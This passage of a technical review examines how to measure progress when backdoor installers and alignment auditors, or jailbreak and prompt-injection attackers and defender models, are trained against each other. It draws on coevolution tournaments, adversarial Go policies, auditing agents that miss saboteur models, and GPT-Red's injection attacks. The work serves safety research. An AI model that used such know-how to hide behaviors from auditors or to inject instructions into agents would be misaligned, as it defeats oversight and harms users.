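A *CIAO plot* (current individual against ancestral opponents) covers the diagonal and the cells below it. After the run, the experimenter tests the best auditor from each round against the best installer from that round and every earlier round, then shades each cell by the result. The plot can show historical progress, because the shading changes smoothly if auditors beat older installers by ever wider margins. If the two sides cycle at regular intervals, diagonal bands appear.

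Real plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, counted 22 plots in earlier publications. Eight showed progress, four showed almost no change, and none had regular bands. The other ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles, which they call "tartan". Some researchers, including Nolfi and Floreano, had taken this pattern as a sign of cycling.

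Cartlidge and Bullock tested that reading with rock-paper-scissors. In their first experiment, each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move, and most mutations were small. The two populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands. In the second experiment, the players were small programs that responded to the opponent's previous moves. A mutation usually changed either nothing or a great deal, so strategies stayed the same for a while and then jumped. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot had a tartan pattern.

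The third experiment used the same programs but let them reproduce at random, regardless of their scores. The plot was tartan again, even though there was no cycle, so a tartan plot can result from either irregular cycling or random drift. An auditing loop might well produce tartan plots, because switching from documents to conversations is also a jump.

A simple record of events better distinguished the irregular cycle from random drift. Cartlidge and Bullock marked each generation in which the best player on one side mostly played paper, or the best player on the other side mostly played rock. In the irregular cycle, paper followed rock six of eight times. Random drift showed no such order. An experimenter could similarly record what the installer plants and which tools the auditor uses, then check whether changes on one side regularly follow changes on the other.

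#### The master tournament

A *master tournament* fills in the whole square, so auditors also face installers from later rounds. Nolfi and Floreano used it to show that their robots had not improved overall in 100 generations. The extra cells are useful because no auditor could have trained against an installer that didn't exist yet. In the example, auditor 20 catches installer 30 more often than auditor 10 does (40% versus 25%), so some of what it learned carried over to a later opponent. This is only weak evidence of global progress, because later installers descend from earlier ones.

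The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of rounds. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, would have needed 250,000 contests for a run of 500 generations, but they tested only every tenth generation, which reduced the number to 2,500. Sampling like this can miss short setbacks but preserves long-term trends. For an auditing loop of 100 rounds, with 16 audits per pairing, the same sampling would reduce 160,000 audits to 1,600.

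The smaller table was still detailed enough to show how one population had lost its lead. One of its early champions could beat every opponent sampled from the other side over the whole run. Selection replaced that champion anyway, because a more specialized creature did even better against the opponent at the time. The other side then found a counter to the specialist and took the lead. In an auditing loop, the best auditor could similarly come from the middle of the run, which is a good reason to save earlier auditors as well as the last one.

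A master tournament is misleading if the experimenter looks only at each player's average score. The average counts a long run of similar installers many times, and it doesn't show which installers' backdoors an auditor misses.

#### The dominance tournament

*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) uses a stricter test that needs fewer contests. The first champion counts as dominant, and a later champion counts as dominant only if it beats every earlier dominant champion. With two populations, it has to beat every dominant champion from the other population.

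For auditing, "beating" an installer could mean finding the hidden behavior in more than half of the audits. Suppose the first auditor is dominant.

1. The installer of round 4 escapes it in 70% of audits and becomes dominant.
2. The auditor of round 7 catches that installer 60% of the time and becomes dominant.
3. The installer of round 12 escapes both dominant auditors in most audits and joins the list.
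4. The auditor of round 15 catches the newest installer 80% of the time but the round 4 installer only 45% of the time, so it does not join.

A list that keeps growing is evidence of historical progress, because a loop that only cycles soon stops adding to it. In the earlier cycle of three auditors and three installers, the list would stop growing after a few rounds.

However, the length of the list is a poor measure of quality. Stanley and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks for duels between simulated robots, which gained energy by eating and lost it by moving. When two robots collided, the one with more energy won. The list averaged 15.2 levels in 13 runs where the networks started small and could grow, and 23.2 levels in five other runs where they started large and could only shrink.

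The shrinking networks were much worse players than the growing ones, even though they seemed to have made more progress. Most of their many levels were small improvements. Stanley and Miikkulainen matched the top player of each run against the dominant players from the runs with growing networks. On average, top players from other growing runs could beat opponents up to 91.4% of the way up the list, while those from the shrinking runs got only 57.3% of the way.

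A good auditor can also fail by chance when each comparison is short. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of catching each of ten dominant installers in any one audit. To pass the test, it must succeed in more than half of its audits against every installer. With 16 audits per installer, its chance of passing is under 4%. With 288, the number of games Stanley and Miikkulainen used per comparison, it would pass more than 99% of the time.

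### Tests that go outside the run

#### Opponents from another run

All three tests use players from a single run. Such players are often alike, and as Cebra and Strang showed, similar competitors can form a consistent ranking even in a game with cycles. A *cross-test* matches players from one run against opponents from another and can provide evidence of global progress.

Miconi and Channon found that testing champions against opponents from another run could reverse the ranking suggested by a single run. They compared the champions of four populations from two runs. Some champions in one population had beaten every opponent in their own run but did rather poorly against the other run's creatures. In another population, no champion had beaten every opponent in its own run, because those opponents were stronger, yet most of its champions did much better against outsiders.

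Nolfi and Pagliuca used cross-tests to compare their four training methods. For auditing, the equivalent would be to run the loop several times from different random starting points and test each run's auditors on the other runs' installers. But separate runs may share a base model, tools and a list of permitted training methods, and so share a blind spot.

#### Does the training score pick the right auditors?

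Edwin de Jong, who designed Maxsolve, proposed a way to check the scoring in 2007. His *objective fitness correlation* compares candidates' training scores with their true quality. It ranges from +1, when the two rise together perfectly, to −1, when one falls as the other rises. In the next invented example, five candidate auditors have the same training scores in two rounds, but their detection rates on held-out installers differ.

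| | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Auditor 3 | Auditor 4 | Auditor 5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training score, both rounds** | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | |
| **Held-out score, round 5** | 30% | 34% | 33% | 39% | 44% | +0.94 |
| **Held-out score, round 50** | 42% | 38% | 45% | 36% | 39% | −0.36 |

In round 5, the auditor with the highest training score also has the highest held-out score. In round 50, the top auditor by training score ranks only third on held-out score, and higher training scores tend to go with lower held-out scores, so the loop may be about to get worse. With only five auditors, the round 50 correlation could easily be due to chance, and testing it properly would require more candidates or several rounds.

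The correlation doesn't measure progress. It can be high in a loop that has stopped producing better candidates, and it can't be calculated if every training score is the same. It also requires a measure of true quality. In the numbers game the researcher can count the ones, but in auditing the best available substitute is a score on held-out installers.

### What happened in Go

Go programs show how much these tests can miss. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo fixed and trained new programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Training the adversaries took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The best adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo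 examined about ten million positions per move.

The adversary was not a strong Go player, and even human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by leading it into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. Since KataGo beats professionals, these results form a cycle. Other researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer as players get stronger. A test against ordinary strong players would never have revealed KataGo's weakness.

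Cross-tests between the leading programs might not have revealed the weakness either, because the attack also worked on several other superhuman programs, which different teams had trained separately but with similar methods. The weakness was found only when someone trained an opponent to look for one.

#### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary won no games against the improved program, but after further training, with 8% of the computing used for the defense, it won 92%. After the developer added more positions to the training, a new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536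 positions per move.

The second defense closely resembles an auditing loop. An adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and the researchers then matched all the adversaries against all the defenders in a master tournament. With a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. The adversaries also did well against earlier defenders. These results were close to those expected from an ideal arms race.

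The final defender, while examining 65,536 positions per move, still lost 42% of its games to the last adversary. Tseng and colleagues then used less than 5% of the defender's training compute to train a new adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. The nine rounds had produced some protection against new adversaries, but much less than the results within the run suggested.

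For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board. The new program still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

A more recent design looks better, but it faced an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed both types of network and reduced the measured chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, using 24 existing games played by the original adversary. KataGo's developer had also stopped that adversary completely, but a retrained version then beat the program, so the 2025 result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against new attacks.

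Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little compute and that finding new attacks was the bottleneck. In their nine-round loop, the adversaries used 18 times as much compute as the defenders. The team suggests faster ways of producing varied attacks, or methods such as PSRO that train against a population of opponents.

In Go, the attackers could query the defender's network as often as they liked. A real installer may not have that kind of access to a company's auditor, which would make an attack harder. But the installer might be able to practice on a public auditor with similar weaknesses.

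### A protocol for auditors

An experiment with an installer and an auditor could combine these tests as follows.

1. *Set aside the final test.* Before training starts, the experimenter reserves a set of clean models and a set of models from held-out installers, and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate.
2. *Freeze both sides at intervals.* Every tenth round, for example, the experimenter saves the auditor and the installer with their instructions, tools and any memory of earlier audits.
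3. *Fill the whole matrix.* Each saved auditor examines new models from each saved installer, not ones it may recognize from training.
4. *Add outside installers.* Some come from separate runs, and others are human teams that have not seen the loop's models.
5. *Train a control auditor.* It starts from the same point as the loop's auditor and gets the same amount of computing, but practices on a fixed, varied pool of models.
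6. *Attack the final auditor.* A new installer trains against the frozen auditor, as the adversaries did in Go.

The control in step 5 is necessary because almost any practice may improve an auditor. These invented results show what could happen without it.

| | Installers from the loop | Separate runs | Human teams | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1% |
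| **Trained in the loop** | 80% | 55% | 42% | 1% |
| **Trained on a fixed pool** | 50% | 54% | 43% | 1% |

The auditor from the loop has improved against every kind of installer, including human teams, which is evidence of global progress. But the control has improved just as much against installers from outside the loop. The loop's only clear advantage is against its own installers, so the experimenter didn't need to train an installer to get the improvement against outside ones.

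The control auditor has to get as much compute as the whole auditing loop, including the installer's share. If the loop divided its compute as the Go experiment did, with 18 parts for the attacker and one for the defender, the control would get 19 times as much compute as the loop's auditor, though some of it would have to go to making the fixed pool of models. A second control that gets only the auditor's share would show how much the extra training matters.

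Step 6 gives an upper limit on the auditor's worst-case detection rate. If the new installer reduces detection to 20%, the worst case is 20% or lower. If it fails to reduce detection, a better installer might still succeed. The report should therefore state how much compute the installer had and what access it had to the auditor.

The held-out models remain a fair test only if nobody uses them to make decisions. An experimenter who checks them every ten rounds and keeps the auditor with the best score is indirectly training on them. The experimenter can avoid this by using part of the set for monitoring and leaving the rest untouched until the end.

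#### How many audits are enough

Suppose the old auditor has a detection rate of 50% and the new one has 60%. The usual formula for the number of audits each of them needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equal auditors to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size (80% *power*). The result is about 385 audits per auditor. Smaller differences need far more, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. To tell a 1% false-alarm rate from a 3% one, each auditor would have to examine about 765 clean models.

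Testing both auditors on the same models often reduces the number of models needed to compare them. If the new auditor succeeds where the old one fails on 15% of models, the reverse happens on 5%, and both get the same result on the rest, about 150 models are enough.

These figures assume that the audits are independent. Models with the same planted behavior are not, because an auditor that misses the behavior in one will probably miss it in the others. If m audits share each behavior, the experimenter has to multiply the number of audits by

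1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same behavior. With ten models per behavior and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 385 audits become about 1,425.

Repeating audits of the same few behaviors therefore has little value after a while, and auditing new behaviors would help much more. *AuditBench* ran 896 audits for each set of tools but covered only 14 behaviors. If the correlation between audits of the same behavior were 0.3, these would be worth about 45 independent audits, and more audits of the same behaviors could not raise that above 47.

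A test of two auditors, however large, compares only those two. To conclude that the loop trains auditors better than the fixed pool does, the experimenter has to repeat the training several times with each method, because coevolution can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

### Behaviors nobody planted

The hardest held-out set consists of behaviors that arose by accident in ordinary training. An auditor that finds them can't be relying on patterns in how any installer plants backdoors.

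There is some evidence that one auditor can find both planted and unplanted behaviors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that Anthropic developed for its assessment of Claude 4. The agent holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel and looks for worrying behavior. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors in test models. It also found behaviors in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, such as a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift into spiritual themes. Its detection rate for unplanted behaviors is unknown, because nobody knows how many it missed.

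Another test suggests that current audits still depend on people. Anthropic ran its pre-release audit on three saboteur models, and the automated agent alone exposed only one. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the agent had scored highest for concerning behavior. Neither the agent's overall figures nor its report had identified the problem.

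Tests before release can also miss a problem that is obvious in use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but none of its release tests specifically tracked flattery.

One response is to make the tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers took recent conversations with a released model, cut them off before a reply, and had an unreleased model write that reply. They then audited the new replies for misbehavior that earlier models had not shown. This generally predicted problems better than traditional evaluations. The method is less suited to finding backdoors, because it will miss any backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the sampled conversations.

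Other problems are discovered only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can use people's reactions in conversations to detect that something went wrong and work out what. An experimenter could also use these discoveries to test an auditor, by saving its report before release and later checking which of the newly discovered behaviors the report had included. This test would miss anything that users don't notice, such as a slight preference for one company's products.

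#### Estimating what everyone missed

The method ecologists use to count animals they can't all catch could give a rough estimate of how many hidden behaviors auditors have missed. Two auditors examine the same model independently, and the experimenter confirms each reported behavior with new prompts. Suppose the first finds 12 real behaviors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's behaviors, so it probably found about half of all of them, which suggests a total of 20. Together the auditors found 16, so about four remain.

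The estimate assumes that all behaviors are equally easy to find. But both auditors will tend to find the obvious behaviors and miss the same difficult ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two auditors from the same training loop would be especially likely to overlap in this way.

#### Are planted behaviors good stand-ins?

The main argument for planting behaviors is that the experimenter knows what an audit should find and can therefore score it. Marks and colleagues gave their model a hidden objective for this reason. Planting also lets experimenters repeat a test with one thing changed, and study dangerous behaviors before they occur in a released model.

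The main objection is that an auditor may learn to detect the planting instead of the behavior. Installers usually add a behavior in a short final stage of training, using examples that all serve one purpose. This may leave traces that a behavior acquired over months of ordinary training would not. The method of planting matters, since it changed the success rate in *AuditBench* by more than a factor of two. Nobody knows which of the benchmark's models, if any, resemble models that acquired a behavior naturally.

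Natural behaviors may be no harder to find than planted ones. Many installers train their models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental habit may describe it freely or show it openly. The choice of planted behaviors may matter more than how hard they are to find. People plant only what they can imagine, so an auditor trained on those behaviors may never learn to notice others.

Some experiments fall between the two. For example, the model that Marks and colleagues trained also exploited mistakes it had never been rewarded for exploiting. An experimenter could go further by giving a model tasks with flawed scoring, letting it learn to exploit the flaws, and auditing whatever other habits develop. The experimenter would cause the problem without choosing its final form, but would have to find out what the model had learned before scoring any auditor.

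The most direct check would be to rank several auditors by their success at finding planted behaviors, rank them again by how many confirmed natural behaviors they find in released models, and compare the rankings. If the rankings agreed, planted behaviors would be useful for choosing between auditors even if they were much easier to find than natural ones. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

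## Attacker and defender language models trained together

The closest large-scale evidence on training installers and auditors together comes from attacker and defender language models trained the same way. The attacker writes prompts meant to make the defender misbehave, and the defender has to resist them. Some of the prompts are *jailbreaks*, which disguise a request for harmful help. Others are *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working on something else.

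Joint training is easier when a defender learns to resist an attacker's prompts than when an auditor learns to find backdoors. The attack is in the defender's input, whereas an auditor has to search for an input that triggers the backdoor and may never find one. The defender's failures are also easy to check, because a program can detect whether an agent deleted a file and a judge model can label a harmful reply. In auditing, the experimenter first has to confirm that the model learned the planted behavior. Each round also takes only one conversation, while a round of auditing takes a training run and an audit.

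### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. A training run took two to four hours on four GPUs.

The training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, trying to make the harmful requests look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious. The rest go to the defender unchanged. The attacker and defender both reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

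A separate judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains points for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses points for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the same scores with the sign reversed. It also earns a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both roles earn one for following the required format.

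Liu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including a version of Llama without its safety training. Eleven of their 14 safety tests used fixed prompts, and the other three used attacks that adapt to the model. On one fixed set of disguised harmful requests, the share of harmful replies fell from 30.3% to 17.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 23.7% to 9.4% for the ordinary Llama model.

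Results against adaptive attacks were more mixed. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate of PAIR, a method that rewrites a prompt after each failure, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack over several conversation turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. That test used only 50 harmful tasks, so the drop was five tasks and could be due to chance.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

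Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the game's Nash equilibrium. It assumes that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0. The theorem states that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender's average to −1. At equilibrium the attacker has nothing to gain by switching, so the defender's average must already be −1.
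3. The defender could refuse everything and average 0. It would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The argument works if the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt. But language models usually pick their replies at random, so it limits only the average score for each prompt. If a defender gives a good reply worth 0.5 points 90% of the time and an unsafe reply worth −1 point 10% of the time, its average score is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, which is above zero.

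The guarantee also allows a defender that refuses everything, which is as useless as an auditor that flags every model. Such a defender can even be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful prompt to which no safe reply scores higher than a refusal. The defender then can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't push the defender's score below zero if it refuses everything.

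The harmless requests in the actual training counter this. The table shows the defender's score if harmfulness and refusal each count for one point.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | 2 | 0 |
| **Harmless answer** | 0 | 2 |
| **Harmful answer** | −2 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, and one that tells them apart averages 2. The attacker now also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request, so it can exploit a defender that refuses too readily. These incentives work only while the experimenter controls the mix of requests. If the attacker could make every request harmful, refusing everything would again be the best policy, so the attacker earns a reward for preserving the original intent.

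Liu and colleagues account for the duty to answer harmless requests by restricting which defenders may play, and argue that the theorem still holds. But the third step of the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. That step needs a different defender, such as one that refuses all harmful requests and no harmless ones. We have to train a real model to learn whether it can do that.

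Including harmless requests in training did not always prevent excessive refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, the ordinary Llama model answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.4% before training. The full method, which adds training on ordinary helpful answers, kept the figure at 93.6%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish whether training will reach an equilibrium. Using one model as both attacker and defender adds a complication, because updating it in one role also changes it in the other. In a sample of attack attempts, the ordinary Llama model refused to write 25.3% of the attacks, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacker role. The Qwen models refused at most 0.11%.

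The theorem has no obvious counterpart for auditing. A defender can refuse any prompt it doesn't understand, but an auditor that has to describe a hidden behavior has no reply that is always good enough.

### Joint training compared with one-sided training

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed attacks, because a defender could become safer even if the attacker didn't learn. The next table compares the two methods on nine measures of how well the defender handles harmful requests. Both methods included the same extra training on helpful answers. The last two columns show harmful replies to disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the data set that also supplied the plain requests for training.

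| Model | Joint training better | Tied | Joint training worse | WildJailbreak, joint | WildJailbreak, fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, 3 billion** | 8 | 0 | 1 | 53.9% | 65.5% |
| **Qwen, 7 billion** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| **Qwen, 14 billion** | 7 | 0 | 2 | 37.2% | 50.5% |
| **Llama, 8 billion** | 2 | 1 | 6 | 21.4% | 25.9% |
| **Llama without safety training** | 7 | 0 | 2 | 24.0% | 43.2% |

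Joint training did better on WildJailbreak for all five models, and its advantage was largest there. On the other measures, the result depended on the model, and many differences were small. For two of the models, joint training was worse on most measures.

The advantage of joint training was clearer without the extra training on helpful answers. In that setting, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful replies to 31.8% of the WildJailbreak requests after joint training and 59.4% after training on fixed attacks. However, both versions became much worse at ordinary conversation. Joint training also took 44% to 48% longer in this comparison and used 50% more training examples, so some of the gain may have come from the additional training.

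#### Separate models for the two roles

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used separate models for the attacker and the defender. They also dropped the zero-sum score, because it lets the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker instead tries to make the defender give helpful answers to harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. A judge picks the better of two replies, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each reply.

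They then changed one part of the method at a time. The entries are attack success rates on three sets of prompts.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| **Attacker learns only the required format** | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| **Judge scores each reply separately** | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| **No averaging of weights** | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

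Training the attacker made the defender safer, but the judge and the averaging mattered more. Averaging means generating the training conversations with a moving average of each model's recent weights instead of its newest version. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models may overfit to recent changes. Averaging loosely resembles fictitious play. A variant trained with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, was unstable, and the defender's validation score eventually fell.

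*MAGIC* (2026) also uses separate models but freezes the attacker while the defender trains, then updates the attacker. Paulus and colleagues argue that alternating this way can be inefficient and unstable, although the changes in the table don't test this. According to Liu and colleagues, DuoGuard (2025) trains an attack generator together with a safety classifier, which takes the defender's place.

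#### Agents that use tools

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends attacker-defender training to agents that use tools. The attacker designs whole tasks, including the user's request, the available tools and the information the tools return. The defender earns one reward for staying safe and another for completing the legitimate part of the task.

The attack success rate on one outside benchmark was 31.0% after training with an attacker that kept producing new tasks but didn't learn. It fell to 22.9% when the attacker learned too, and to 17.8% when training also gave more weight to tasks on which the defender's results varied. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the rate barely differed between the full method (6.2%) and training with the attacker that didn't learn (6.7%).

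Wang and colleagues also found that the weighting has to apply to both sides. Applying it to only one side lowered the attack success rate even further on the first benchmark, but left the defender worse at ordinary simulated household tasks than joint training without weighting did. Ranking defenders by attack success rate alone can therefore put the wrong one first, much as ranking detectors by detection rate can if false alarms aren't counted.

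Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, studied prompt injections in seven domains, such as shopping and banking. Their attacker saw how the agent responded to one injection and could adjust the next. They also kept separate archives of attackers and defenders. In tasks with an injection, 40% of the training paired the current attacker with the current defender, 50% paired one of them with an archived opponent, and 10% used fixed attacks.

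| Defender | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| **Trained on fixed attacks** | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| **Joint training, no archive** | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| **Joint training with archive** | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| **The same, plus demonstrations** | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The archive and the learning attacker each helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the final step, in which the defender imitated stronger models that had completed the tasks despite the attacks. A program checked that each demonstration was safe and successful.

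Joint training also contributed to that last step. Zhang and colleagues gave demonstrations to defenders that had not been through the loop. Attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time when the demonstrations came from encounters with fixed attacks, but 6.0% when they came from encounters with the loop's attackers, so the loop's attackers were useful even to these defenders. For defenders that had been through the loop, the corresponding rates were 9.0% and 0.25%.

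### When attackers repeat themselves

A defender learns little from an attacker that keeps using the same tactic. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender and sorted a sample of its attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the sample. When the attacker and defender were trained together, the attacker's most common tactic accounted for only 29.8%.

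They summarized the variety as an *effective number of tactics*, 2^H, where

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is each tactic's share of the attacks. Four equally common tactics give exactly 4, and a single tactic gives 1. The attacker trained alone scored 1.9 and the jointly trained one 4.6. By another measure, which compares the attacks' meanings, joint training made attacks 17.8% more diverse.

Against a fixed defender, a trick that works once will keep working, so training doesn't push the attacker to find others. A defender that learns makes the trick less effective. However, joint training without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so a learning defender alone was not enough to produce variety.

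More varied attacks also didn't always produce safer defenders. The Qwen models trained without private reasoning did better than those trained with the full method on most measures of handling harmful requests, despite facing less varied attacks. They answered somewhat fewer harmless requests, which may explain part of the difference.

OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-Red, an attacker it trained to find prompt injections. In early experiments, the attacker learned alongside a single defender but still often settled on a narrow class of attacks. To address this, the researchers trained it against many defenders, especially ones that were strong against different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each defender's weaknesses.

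*GPT-Red* describes an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. When the researchers tried the attacks that succeeded against each defender on the other eight, they often failed, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. But the experiment doesn't show how much variety the extra defenders added, because there is no matching measurement for an attacker trained against one defender.

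The equivalent in an auditing loop would be to train the installer against several auditors that use different methods. Some of these could be saved auditors, but only if their weaknesses differ.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is by far the largest of these experiments. Its training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Each round works as follows:

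1. The researchers' program picks a task, a defender and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a search result. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent leak a file.
2. The attacker tries out different versions on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender continues its task from the point where the attack appears.
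5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

In smaller experiments, the researchers compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender first, and a model that learned along with the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust.

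The final attacker, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI models. On tasks from a 2025 prompt injection competition, which were not part of its training, it succeeded in substantially more cases than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could not test its attacks first. On ten other held-out tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals, including changing a price, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

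OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the new model could resist attacks it hadn't seen, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one data set from each domain and the entire coding-agent domain. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in its best.

GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition tasks succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the recorded human attacks from the competition, after the researchers corrected a grading error. The share of attacks resisted in one class of direct attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

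These are large improvements, but the experiment does not isolate their cause. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, and OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 was also not one of the defenders trained alongside GPT-Red. The results are therefore better evidence that joint training produces a useful attacker than that it directly produces a robust defender.

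### Progress against old and new opponents

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both the attacker and the defender improved a great deal. The first attacker succeeded 55.8% of the time against the untrained defender, and the last attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against that same defender. The last attacker succeeded only 49.8% of the time against the last defender, so comparing just the first and last matchups would miss the improvement on both sides.

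Wang and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of the run, using 100 starting points held out of training. Later versions of each side did better against every version of the other, which is historical progress on both sides with no sign of cycling. The attacker also improved against models outside the run. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

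The GPT-Red researchers made a similar comparison in one of their smaller experiments. Attack success repeatedly rose during training and then dropped as the defender learned to resist. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against all the saved defenders, so they were not just cycling back to old methods. The researchers describe this result only for attackers, whereas an auditing loop needs the defender to improve.

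In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker. In the main test, where the attacker came from the training loop, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against the final defender. When four saved attackers each made two attempts at every task, at least one attempt succeeded on 5.0% of the tasks. On another benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as an adaptive attacker, the success rate was 14.1%.

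The demonstrations reduced attack success from 25.8% to 0.2% in the main test, but only from 15.8% to 14.1% against GPT-5.4. The tasks also differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. On two benchmarks with fixed attacks, the demonstrations reduced the rates from 17.1% to 2.5% and from 17.4% to 2.0%. The defender made real progress outside the training loop, but much less against a new attacker that could adapt.

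Paulus and colleagues ran a cross-test of this kind on Self-RedTeam, using their own attacker. With ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 40.9% against the version trained with Self-RedTeam. For Llama, the figures were 34.4% and 15.9%. The trained defenders were therefore safer against another team's attacker, though it still succeeded on many requests.

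| | Opponents from other stages of the run | Attackers from outside the run | New attacker trained against the final defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liu and colleagues** | Not reported | Fixed and adaptive attacks; another team's attacker | Not reported |
| ***GPT-Red*** | Attackers tested against saved defenders | Recorded human attacks on GPT-5.6 | Not reported |
| **Wang and colleagues** | Both sides tested | Outside benchmarks | Not reported |
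| **Zhang and colleagues** | Saved attackers | GPT-5.4 and fixed attacks | Yes, starting from one of the loop's attackers |

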